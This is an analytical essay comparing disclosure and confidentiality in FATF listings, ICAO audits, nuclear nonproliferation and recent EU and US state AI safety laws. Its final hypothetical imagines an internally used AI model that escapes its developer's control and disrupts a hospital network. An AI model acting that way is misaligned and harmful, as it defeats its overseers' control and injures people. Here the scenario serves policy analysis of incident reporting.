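FATF's recommendations are not binding and it cannot fine anyone, so a listing matters only if others react to it. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019), Julia Morse argues that banks and investors do react. She describes a listing as information about risk. Banks and investors may restrict a listed country's access to capital, which gives a government that competes for their money a reason to change its laws.

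Morse found that international banks moved resources away from listed states, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

Her findings could have another explanation. FATF lists countries that have weak laws and have just promised to improve them, so some of the new laws may have come from the action plans and repeated reviews, with banks contributing little. A law is also easier to pass than to enforce, which is why FATF rates laws and effectiveness separately.

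Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reported preliminary results that cast doubt on the market explanation, and said earlier research had done the same. Listing may still have an effect, since a government might reform because it is embarrassed or because its officials now have to report progress to FATF three times a year. But if banks matter less than Morse thinks, another organisation could not expect the same results just by publishing a list and waiting for investors to respond.

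There is also evidence that listings do harm. Research on listings up to 2021 linked them to falls in stock-market value between 2010 and 2015, which seemed to reverse as countries fixed their failures. It also found less development aid and World Bank lending in most phases after 2010, and slower economic growth while countries worked to get off the list. These are correlations, and countries with weak economies may be more likely to be listed. Still, any harm from a listing may fall on people who had no part in their government's failures.

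FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer from a grey-listed country, and American rules don't require it either, according to the National Law Review. But a bank may find it cheaper to turn away a small importer than to investigate one, since it could face a large fine for missing a money launderer and would lose little by dropping an honest customer. FATF seems aware of this danger, as it has warned that the extra checks on Myanmar should not disrupt humanitarian aid or money that migrants send home.

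### The complaint of unequal treatment

Critics complain that FATF's lists fall mainly on poor or politically weak countries. In October 2026 Giles Thomson, FATF's president, said assessors had rated 84% of outcomes in the world's least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. That is an average of about nine of the 11 outcomes per country, and low ratings on six are enough for a review. FATF gives priority to countries with larger financial sectors, such as those with at least $5 billion in assets, which spares some of the smallest countries.

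The low ratings may well be accurate, but it is unfair that a country with few trained investigators can end up on the same list as one that tolerates money laundering. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that the FATF plenary has agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries. These could help if they focus on the reforms that matter most.

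The charge of political bias is harder to judge. A FATF member or regional body can nominate a country for review because of a specific threat, whatever its ratings. By 2023 such a nomination had led to a listing only once, when FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018 at the request of the United States. The consensus rule could also help a powerful member keep itself or an ally off the list.

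But belonging to the EU or FATF has not always kept a country off the grey list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) records that FATF removed Croatia, an EU member, from the list in June of that year. South Africa, a FATF member, spent more than two and a half years on it. FATF is due to publish its latest evaluation of the United States in December 2026. The thresholds for a review are public, so anyone will be able to check whether the American ratings would trigger one.

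### How ICAO opened its safety audits

ICAO's first assessment programme, in the 1990s, was voluntary, and only the assessed state received the results, according to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. Within two years ICAO had carried out 67 assessments, which showed that weak safety oversight was a worldwide problem. Audits became mandatory in 1999, and ICAO began sharing summaries with all member states on a secure website. It later gave them access to the full reports.

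The public still depended on the audited government for the results. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) describes a confidentiality policy under which ICAO did not give results to individuals or private organisations unless the state had disclosed them. Some states released theirs voluntarily, including Australia, which posted an entire confidential report.

In March 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal to discuss making the audit results public. Six African states, Panama and Cuba objected that publication could hurt their airlines or tourism, according to FlightGlobal's *ICAO U-turn paves way for national safety records to be made public*. Assad Kotaite, ICAO's president, then offered states two years to improve their oversight before publication, and within half an hour several opponents had changed sides. Many asked for help to pay for the improvements, and the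 World Bank and the European Commission replied that they would support only states that agreed to disclosure.

Publication still required each state's consent, but refusing became awkward. ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Conference on a Global Strategy* (2006) records the agreement that states should consent by 23 March 2008, after which ICAO would publicly name those that had not. ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006) announced that about 70 had agreed by the end of the meeting. The number reached 87 by May 2007, and every member had consented by mid-2008.

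Many states, however, agreed to release very little. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that 14 of the 28 states whose results from the new round of audits were on the site had released only a chart, and another 47 had agreed to release only a chart. A consent rule backed by public naming can therefore get every state to take part, but governments will tend to choose the least revealing option.

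### Urgent safety concerns and what stays private

An audit score does not necessarily show whether passengers are in immediate danger, so ICAO created a separate category, the significant safety concern. It applies when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by letting a company or person keep using a licence or other approval without meeting the minimum standards. From 2007 ICAO reported unresolved concerns only to member states. The United States argued in *Transparency of Safety Data* (2010) that travellers also had a right to know, and that year ICAO's Assembly told its Council to find a way to publish the concerns.

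ICAO now posts an unresolved concern on its secure website, then publishes it if the state does not fix the problem within 90 days. In June 2022 it notified members of a concern about aircraft registered in both Russia and another country. The dual registration raised doubts about whether the aircraft's airworthiness certificates were valid. By 15 September a red flag had appeared beside Russia's name on the public site.

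The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) called the flag politically motivated. It objected that ICAO had not done a new on-site audit, and pointed to Russia's score of 80.69% on the last one, in 2014–2015. A good overall score does not refute the flag, because a safety concern can involve a single type of approval. Russia's objection to the wording is stronger. The flag covers the whole field of airworthiness and comes with a standard description, although Russia says that thousands of its aircraft have only one registration. Russia asked ICAO to publish the detailed grounds for such a flag, whereas Iran has mostly asked the IAEA to publish less.

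ICAO would lose nothing by publishing a little more in this case. It already gives the detailed findings to every member government, and one sentence identifying the affected aircraft would help passengers without revealing anything dangerous.

Security audits, which cover areas such as baggage screening and access to restricted parts of airports, need different treatment because a published weakness could help an attacker choose a target. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains that even other governments get only two charts from these audits. If auditors find an urgent problem, the state has at most 15 days after formal notice to deal with it. ICAO then tells all members that the concern exists but withholds the details.

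| Result | Member states see | The public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety audit | Detailed findings | Scores by technical area |
| Unresolved safety concern | Notice and detailed findings | A flag and a standard description, after 90 days |
| Security audit | Two charts | Nothing from ICAO |
| Unresolved security concern | Notice that it exists | Nothing from ICAO |

### When publication has force

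Publication works best when the people who read the result risk little by acting on it. A bank can turn away business from a small economy without seeing the evidence behind a listing, because it loses little if the listing is wrong. Governments deciding whether to impose sanctions on a rival need much more evidence. Because banks can act so readily, a listing is powerful even when it contains few details, but a mistaken one could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it. Iran and North Korea have less to fear from another bad report, since sanctions already keep most foreign banks away.

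The result also has to be simple enough to use. An ICAO safety concern is a judgement on a government's oversight, and ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* warns that it does not necessarily indicate a fault in a particular airline or aircraft. A foreign regulator can follow up the details, but a passenger choosing a flight can do little with a safety concern. The EU's air safety list is easier to use because it names the airlines banned from EU airspace. It included 154 airlines in June 2026 (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*). The EU also lists airlines that don't fly there, so travellers can avoid them elsewhere.

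Governments have more reason to fix problems if they know how to get off a list, although getting off can still take years. ICAO identified a concern about how Haiti certified airlines in December 2012 and removed it from the public site only in October 2019, according to its *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)* (2019). In June 2026 the EU removed all airlines certified in Kyrgyzstan from its list in recognition of 20 years of progress in safety oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Public pressure cannot train inspectors, so the World Bank and the European Commission were right to offer money along with disclosure in 2006, even if the condition was harsh.

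Another weakness of ICAO's scores is that some are very old. A working paper from ICAO (2026) gives South Korea 98.25% for its supervision of aerodromes, based on an audit in May 2008. ICAO plans to audit the country again in December 2026, but states can ask to postpone. Bahrain put off an audit from December 2025 to the following summer and then postponed it again. It may have had good reasons, but a government with a flattering old score has little incentive to accept a new audit. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the official who oversees the audits said there was a clear need to explore time limits on old results, although ICAO had made no formal decision.

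## What research finds about exposing violations or handling them quietly

Governments that respond to a rival's breach of an arms treaty risk more than banks that act on a FATF listing. Scholars disagree about whether publicizing the breach helps these governments. Some expect exposure to make violators comply, while others think most breaches should be handled through private dialogue with the state concerned. More recent research suggests that exposure can lead other states to break the rules too, and that secrecy can help inspectors find violations.

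### Two views of why states break rules

The enforcement view assumes that governments cheat when they benefit from it. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) cites work by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom on states that break rules for high short-term gains. Publicity can make cheating less attractive. According to a review of this argument in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018), publicity can damage a violator's reputation, stir up pressure at home and abroad, and help other governments coordinate a punishment. It can also reassure governments that comply, because a state that expects to hear about cheating has less reason to cheat first out of fear.

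Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out the managerial view in a 1993 article, *On Compliance*. They argued that states often break treaties without having calculated that they would benefit. The wording may be ambiguous, or a government may lack the capacity to do what it promised. They thought a treaty needed an acceptable overall level of compliance, not perfect obedience. On this view, a public accusation does little for a government that has misread a rule or cannot train its inspectors, so its partners should first clarify the rule or offer help. They can do this openly, as when aviation authorities agreed to publish audit results while donors offered money for improvements.

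Each view fits some breaches. Honest mistakes in a first nuclear declaration call for a conversation, while a hidden weapons programme probably calls for pressure. But inspectors may not know at first which they have found.

Most evidence on public criticism comes from research on human rights. Carnegie and Carson report that in most studies, condemnation typically leads governments to comply, but they cite Emilie Hafner-Burton's work as an exception. Her 2008 study of 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 found that governments often reduced some abuses after public criticism but continued or even increased others. The effect of criticism is hard to isolate because critics tend to single out governments that already behave badly.

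These findings may not apply to arms treaties. Carnegie and Carson note that human rights violations often pose little threat to other states, whereas a secret weapon does threaten them, so exposing one can change how the violator's neighbours act.

### When exposure could make others cheat

Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken a treaty in two ways. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, each exposed breach raises the known rate of noncompliance, so other governments expect less disapproval if they break the rule themselves. Economists and sociologists have similarly found that people who cannot see others cheating on their taxes tend to underestimate how many do. In the threat mechanism, a state learns that a neighbour is arming and arms in self-defence.

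One model has three players: an enforcer such as the United States, a state that may seek nuclear weapons, and a neighbour that may follow. The enforcer sees a breach but the neighbour does not. The enforcer publicises any breach that it can reverse. It hides a breach that it cannot reverse if the neighbour would arm only on learning of the breach.

In an example with invented numbers, arming would leave the neighbour 2 units worse off if the first state had no weapons, but 3 units better off if it had them. The neighbour thinks there is a 60% chance that the first state has too little interest in weapons to seek them, and a 50% chance that the enforcer could reverse any programme. If the neighbour hears nothing, either the first state is innocent (60%) or the enforcer is hiding a breach (40% × 50% = 20%). The expected loss from arming is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the expected gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6,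 so the neighbour holds back. If the enforcer had revealed a breach, the neighbour would have armed.

Concealment works only while other states find silence reassuring. If the neighbour put the chance of innocence at 20%, the expected loss from arming would fall to 0.4 and the expected gain would rise to 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.2. The neighbour would then arm without any evidence, perhaps against a state that had done nothing wrong. Carnegie and Carson accept that an enforcer that habitually hides breaches may weaken a treaty in this way.

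The model supports the threat mechanism better than the pessimism mechanism because it assumes that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply. That assumption leaves out most of the pessimism mechanism. To support the pessimism mechanism, Carnegie and Carson rely more on government documents, such as a State Department memo warning that other capable countries would be less likely to sign the NPT if Israel were known to have a bomb.

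They tested the theory on 13 cases of secret nuclear programmes, counting Iraq before and after 1990 separately. For each, they used declassified American documents and historical studies to judge what officials in Washington had expected.

| | Washington thought it could stop the programme | Washington doubted it could stop the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
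| High risk that others would follow | Publicised: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Obscured: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

Israel is the clearest case of concealment. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and could not be made to give it up. American officials feared that Arab states would seek a Soviet nuclear guarantee or their own weapons. In July, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September, Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status hidden.

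With South Korea, the United States had much more leverage. After detecting a weapons programme in 1975, it threatened to cut military aid and made loans for South Korea's nuclear industry conditional on the country ratifying the NPT. South Korea suspended talks on a reprocessing plant in January 1976 and the whole formal programme that December. With Brazil, American officials doubted that pressure would work but saw little risk of an arms race with Argentina. They publicised the programme, and their pressure angered Brazil and Argentina so much that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear technology.

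All 13 cases fit the theory, although Carnegie and Carson say that other motives could also explain the American silence on Pakistan. The United States also hid the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies, so protecting friends, an explanation they considered, does not account for every case. Iraq was a member of the NPT, so the silence was not limited to countries outside the treaty either.

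This fit is less impressive because Carnegie and Carson define publicity broadly. They count a violation as publicised if the United States told other governments or international organisations about it, even privately. In the South Korean case, American officials quietly consulted possible nuclear suppliers and leaked information to newspapers, but avoided officially criticising an ally in public. Much of what diplomats would call quiet diplomacy therefore counts as publicity. We can learn more from these cases about whether to share evidence with anyone than about whether to publish it.

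The documents also show why American officials hid a breach, but they don't show that hiding it worked. Egypt's president had warned of a possible Israeli arsenal as early as 1960, and The New York Times reported on the bomb in 1970. Arab governments might have held back for other reasons, such as a lack of money or expertise. The clear drawback of concealment in Iraq's case was that other countries learned how far its programme had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. Carnegie and Carson think fear of further concealment may have helped persuade states to give the IAEA more power.

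A treaty secretariat cannot easily copy the American approach. The IAEA's Board has a duty to report noncompliance, and if members learned that the agency had hidden a breach, they would have little reason to trust its other reports. Reporting every breach gives members more confidence that an organisation has found none when it reports none, but it also exposes breaches that nobody can reverse.

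### The disclosure dilemma

A government may want to expose a violation but fear what else the evidence would reveal. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. It arises only when disclosure would bring both an "incrimination benefit", a gain from proving another's guilt or one's own innocence, and an "adaptation cost", the harm done when others change their behaviour in response. A satellite picture of a hidden nuclear site may convince other governments, but the next violator may learn from it to build underground.

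During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered. Disclosing evidence can also do harm when it contains companies' secrets. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of subsidising its aircraft industry, the Canadian government withheld much of the information that might have cleared it, according to a draft chapter of the book.

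A government can leave sensitive details out of a public accusation, but those details are often what make it believable. Other governments know that an accuser may have reasons to lie, so they discount a claim made without evidence. The United States faced this difficulty when it accused Russia over the 9M729 missile without publishing the test data.

Carnegie and Carson propose that an international organisation receive the evidence in confidence, check it and publish only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia did something close to this. At first the United States withheld intelligence from the prosecutor. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential information, American officials supplied intelligence that helped it indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.

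*Sensitive Information in Global Governance*, a chapter of the same book, covers a sample of 106 organisations, and Carnegie and Carson say that almost half have a process for protecting sensitive information. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, has three levels of classification for sensitive banking documents. The existence of a process does not show that it works, and the OPCW's experience suggests that an organisation may go decades without a formal test of its remedies for leaks.

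The danger of disclosure also varies. Carnegie and Carson point out that a violator may already know about a satellite, or may learn about it from the disclosure but be unable to afford to move its programme underground. Suppliers of intelligence should therefore have to explain what harm they expect from publication, since they can cite the need to protect sources and methods even when disclosure would be harmless.

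Confidential channels give informed governments much influence. A state can supply evidence against its rivals and say nothing about its friends, and the organisation may never know what it is missing. Its conclusions could then each be accurate but together give a biased picture of who breaks the rules.

### Did better secrecy reduce nuclear cheating?

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested their argument on the IAEA, using an analysis of all nuclear proliferation cases and new data on intelligence that governments had given the agency. They concluded that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

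The conclusion about sharing is the more convincing of the two. A government that fears for its sources has a direct reason to care how the agency stores its files, and more than ten states eventually supplied intelligence on Iran. But governments may have already wanted to share intelligence and pressed the agency to improve its security for that reason. The discovery of Iraq's programme would have given them reason to do both.

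Other changes at the IAEA during the same period make it much harder to credit secrecy with the fall in suspected facilities. Until the Gulf War, inspectors mostly accounted for nuclear material at sites that states had declared. Afterwards the agency began to concentrate on finding undeclared activities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). The 1997 confidentiality regime also coincided and partly overlapped with the Additional Protocol, which both required secrecy and widened inspectors' access.

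Carnegie and Carson themselves write that the end of the Cold War also made it easier to organise pressure on violators. Brazil dismantled its secret programme in 1990, before these reforms could have had any effect. Inspectors can now also find hidden work through commercial satellite pictures and environmental sampling, without relying on another government's secrets.

The number of suspected facilities is also hard to interpret. Better intelligence should at first increase it, because inspectors would hear about more sites. A later fall could mean that states had stopped building secret facilities or had become better at hiding them. A stronger test would use cases where an organisation improved its protection of secrets while its inspectors' powers stayed the same. Until someone finds such cases, it is reasonable to believe that confidentiality helped the IAEA obtain evidence, but not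 to assume that it reduced proliferation by itself.

Too much secrecy may have slowed the agency's reforms. In 2012 the Carnegie Endowment reported that some governments complained of an "information deficit" about where safeguards were heading, and warned that this could delay the reforms or postpone them indefinitely. Governments might accept that the agency must hide its sources but still want to know how it decides which countries to examine more closely.

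### How denials and excuses work

Even a well-supported finding has to compete with the accused government's reply. Morse and Pratt studied this competition with survey experiments. In September 2024 they asked about 2,800 Americans to imagine that an unnamed country had been accused of invading its neighbour or of imprisoning its political opponents. The government either declined to comment or gave one of three replies:

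- It denied the facts, for example by blaming separatists for the attack.
- It admitted the act but said that the international rule was obsolete.
- It admitted the act but offered an excuse, such as the need to defend itself against terrorists.

Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a UN expert body. Morse and Pratt combined answers about four possible punishments, including economic sanctions, into one measure of willingness to punish.

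| Reply, compared with no comment | Change in willingness to punish | After a UN rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Down 0.16 | Effect disappeared |
| Attack on the rule | No statistically significant change | No significant further change |
| Excuse | Down 0.28 | Recovered by about 0.10 |

A denial had an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which implies roughly a third for an excuse. These effects are modest, but the effect of an excuse was about 50% larger than that of a country's history of obeying international law. Denials worked by making people less certain the government was guilty, while excuses made them less outraged.

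Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 government officials recruited through LinkedIn and found a similar overall pattern. Excuses seemed to work on officials from richer countries such as the United States and Britain but not on those from countries such as India and Nigeria, while denials showed the opposite pattern, though these differences were not statistically significant. Only about 2% of the people contacted took part, and more than half of the sample was American, so the results are weak evidence of how officials in general would react.

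The most encouraging result for treaty bodies is that a short UN statement was enough to cancel the effect of a denial. In the invasion scenario, the UN expert body said that physical evidence and eyewitness testimony confirmed the attack, but respondents did not see any of that evidence. Telling respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias made no clear difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

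A finding is harder to defend in a real dispute than it was in the experiment. Respondents read only one rebuttal from the government of an imaginary country. They did not see leaked documents from dissenting inspectors, as the public did after Douma, or years of accusations against the organisation's leaders. The experiment also concerned an invasion, which is easier to understand than a discrepancy in nuclear accounts. It shows that people will sometimes believe a finding without seeing the evidence, but not how long they would keep believing it under attack.

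Excuses could be a particular problem for the IAEA. Its Board's findings against North Korea and Iran rested largely on failures to cooperate, which are hard to deny. But a government can say that it kept inspectors out to protect its security. The UN's message only partly overcame excuses of this kind, so a finding that is easy to prove may be less effective at persuading others to punish the breach.

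### Disagreements about facts and about goals

Some of these disputes are about facts. The enforcement and managerial views differ over how often governments break rules deliberately, and evidence from government archives could help settle that. Documents from Egypt or Syria, unlike American ones, could show whether a public announcement of Israel's bomb would have changed either country's plans. The effect of the IAEA's confidentiality rules is also a factual question, though the reforms of the 1990s make it hard to answer.

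Other disagreements are about whose interests should come first. When the United States hid Israel's nuclear weapon, it put the future of the NPT ahead of Israel's neighbours' interest in knowing what they faced. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that states most concerned with defending themselves may want as much information as possible, even if sharing it leads to more proliferation. Better evidence about arms races would not settle whether a government is entitled to make that trade-off for other states.

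Someone could accept that confidential channels bring inspectors better evidence and still object that citizens should be able to check decisions that may lead to sanctions or war. The Chemical Weapons Convention only partly addresses this objection, because it gives the right to compliance data to governments but not to the public.

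## Trade secrets and public reporting in AI law

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, laws on advanced AI in the European Union and three American states give officials far more information than they give the public. These laws regulate companies rather than governments, so the developer takes the place of the inspected state. A company has less power than a state to keep inspectors out, but it can claim that much of what they want to see is a trade secret.

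### What the EU can ask for

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for those that pose systemic risk, meaning that their misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

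In the Commission's online text of the EU AI Act, *Article 53* requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Developers must also give a smaller set of documents to companies that build products on the model. The article requires them to publish only a summary of the content they used for training.

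The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that the Commission may ask for the source code, the model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model when it carries out an evaluation. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, if this is necessary to protect the evaluation.

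Switching off the logs prevents a company from learning which tests to prepare for. But the company then can't check whether an evaluator copied something irrelevant, whereas a government can check this after an OPCW inspection. An independent party could hold a sealed log and open it only if the company later suspected a leak.

A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access risks a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum is 3% for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

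### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the law to protect the confidential information they obtain. This protection covers trade secrets and source code, as well as investigations, court proceedings and national security. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. Article 53 applies these rules to general-purpose models, and the July regulation applies them to outside experts.

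Deleting data leaves less for a thief to steal from a regulator, but it could also prevent anyone from re-examining an old decision. People should eventually be able to re-examine decisions about Iraq using UNMOVIC's closed files.

Governments outside the EU have no right to this information. Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. OPCW members, by contrast, have a right to data on each other's compliance.

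### Full reports and shorter published versions

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another way that it complies.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Companies must write a framework that explains how they manage risk in general, and a report on each model. The AI Office receives both documents unredacted, except for any redactions to a model report that national security law requires.

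The public may get much less information. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a model report must still describe, in general terms, the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

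The necessity condition is the weak point, because the company first judges whether the public needs a summary. It also leaves the company some choice over harmless details. For instance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks, and for checking that the system works. Publishing this would not help anyone copy or attack a model, and would let outsiders see whether anyone independent of the product team could delay a release.

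### A case against a developer

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. It can also appoint outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the rest of the file, normally without redactions. These advisers may not show the documents to the developer, and for three years after the investigation they must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer or a competitor.

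When Iran had to answer intelligence files that it had seen only in part, the IAEA had no arrangement for experts to read the files in confidence. An accused government would probably not trust experts who couldn't tell it what they had read. But if the supplier had agreed, the experts could at least have tested whether the files were authentic without learning who supplied them.

The July regulation also makes it harder for companies to make blanket claims of confidentiality. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim, provide a redacted version of the document and briefly describe every redaction. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may disclose even a genuine business secret if an overriding interest justifies it. The company has a week to object, and the Commission must then give reasons and at least another week's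 notice before disclosing it. The OPCW's secretariat has no such power over the confidentiality markings that states choose.

Neither Article 101 nor the July regulation requires the Commission to publish a decision against a developer. Article 101 requires only that information on fines go "as appropriate" to the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. But the regulation lets the Commission ask companies to identify any business secrets in a decision, so the Commission presumably expects to publish some decisions. It would probably want to announce a large fine anyway, if only to deter other companies.

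Still, the omission is odd, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the Commission to publish its main decisions against online platforms. Without a similar duty in the AI rules, the Commission is free to settle an embarrassing case quietly. A fined developer could appeal to the Court of Justice, which normally publishes its judgments, but a company that wanted to avoid publicity could pay the fine instead.

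### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

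The AI Office's letters requested information about AI models, and Article 91 requires a model's developer to reply. The Office called each letter a "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient because, according to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished product.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, revealed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices"), but did not say which companies had received them. Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and still had not named them. Arab48 says these replies concern safety and security, although Mondaq's figure of more than 30 refers to the requests about training content.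 A request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

Withholding the names in the safety requests is reasonable, since customers might mistake a question for an accusation. The case for withholding names is weaker for the companies without training summaries, because anyone can check whether a developer has published one, so naming the company would reveal no secret. If the Commission named them, it would need to explain that the Act gives older models extra time to comply, so a missing summary is not always a breach.

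### California's published promises and confidential reports

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report summarizes their risk assessments and discloses whether outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

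SB 53 requires a developer that redacts something to keep the full text for five years and to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The description is useful if it is specific. If a company says it removed instructions for bypassing a safeguard, readers know what is missing and an attacker isn't helped, but "confidential business information" could describe almost anything. Unlike the EU's July regulation, SB 53 doesn't set up a procedure for an official to challenge a particular redaction.

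The state gets other information in confidence. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovery, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the developer's incident report explains why the incident qualifies, gives a short, plain account of it and states whether it involved internal use of a model.

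These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The office or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents. Few companies are large enough for the main rules to apply, so readers may be able to guess which company had an unusual incident. If the office removes enough detail to prevent this, the report may contain little more than the number of incidents. That would be a greater loss than with the OPCW's inspection totals, because every entry in California's report will concern an actual incident.

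### Audits in Illinois and incidents in New York

Readers of California's published frameworks can see what a company has promised, but can't easily check whether it has kept its word. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for checking this. Illinois added one in 2026 with SB 315.

From 2028, Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor must explain each departure from the law and recommend improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

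Lawyers differ on which version of the audit report the state receives. Cooley (2026) says that the developer provides the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while Skadden's wording suggests that they get the redacted copy. If Skadden is right, officials might see no more than the public unless they asked for the full report.

The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Illinois could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself. It could also ask them to confirm that each redaction is justified, since they will have read the full text.

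New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as sharing the same basic template. For incidents, New York's main difference from California is a shorter deadline, with developers required to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

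New York's reports go to the state rather than directly to the public. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will issue annual reports on its work. In Illinois, the auditor's findings appear company by company, so the public could learn more about a missed safety test there than about a serious accident in New York.

### Who would learn of an invented breach

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for the ability to break into computer networks. To meet a deadline, it releases one model without the test. A month later, a copy that its engineers are using escapes their control and disrupts a hospital's network, seriously injuring a patient. The developer has signed the EU's Code and is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply.

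| | Under the EU rules | Under California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | The full framework, the model report and an incident report. It can request test records and examine the model | The published documents and a short incident report, which need not mention the missed test |
| A foreign government | Nothing automatically, but the Commission may share details under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing automatically, but the state may inform the federal government, which could pass on a warning |
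| A citizen | Any summaries the developer publishes, and the result of the case if the Commission announces it | The promise of outside testing, the transparency report and, later, an anonymised account of the incident |

A careful reader in California might discover the missed test, because the company must state in its transparency report whether outside evaluators took part. If the company told the truth, its two published documents would contradict each other. But the reader could not connect the missed test to the hospital unless the company, the hospital or a journalist revealed more.

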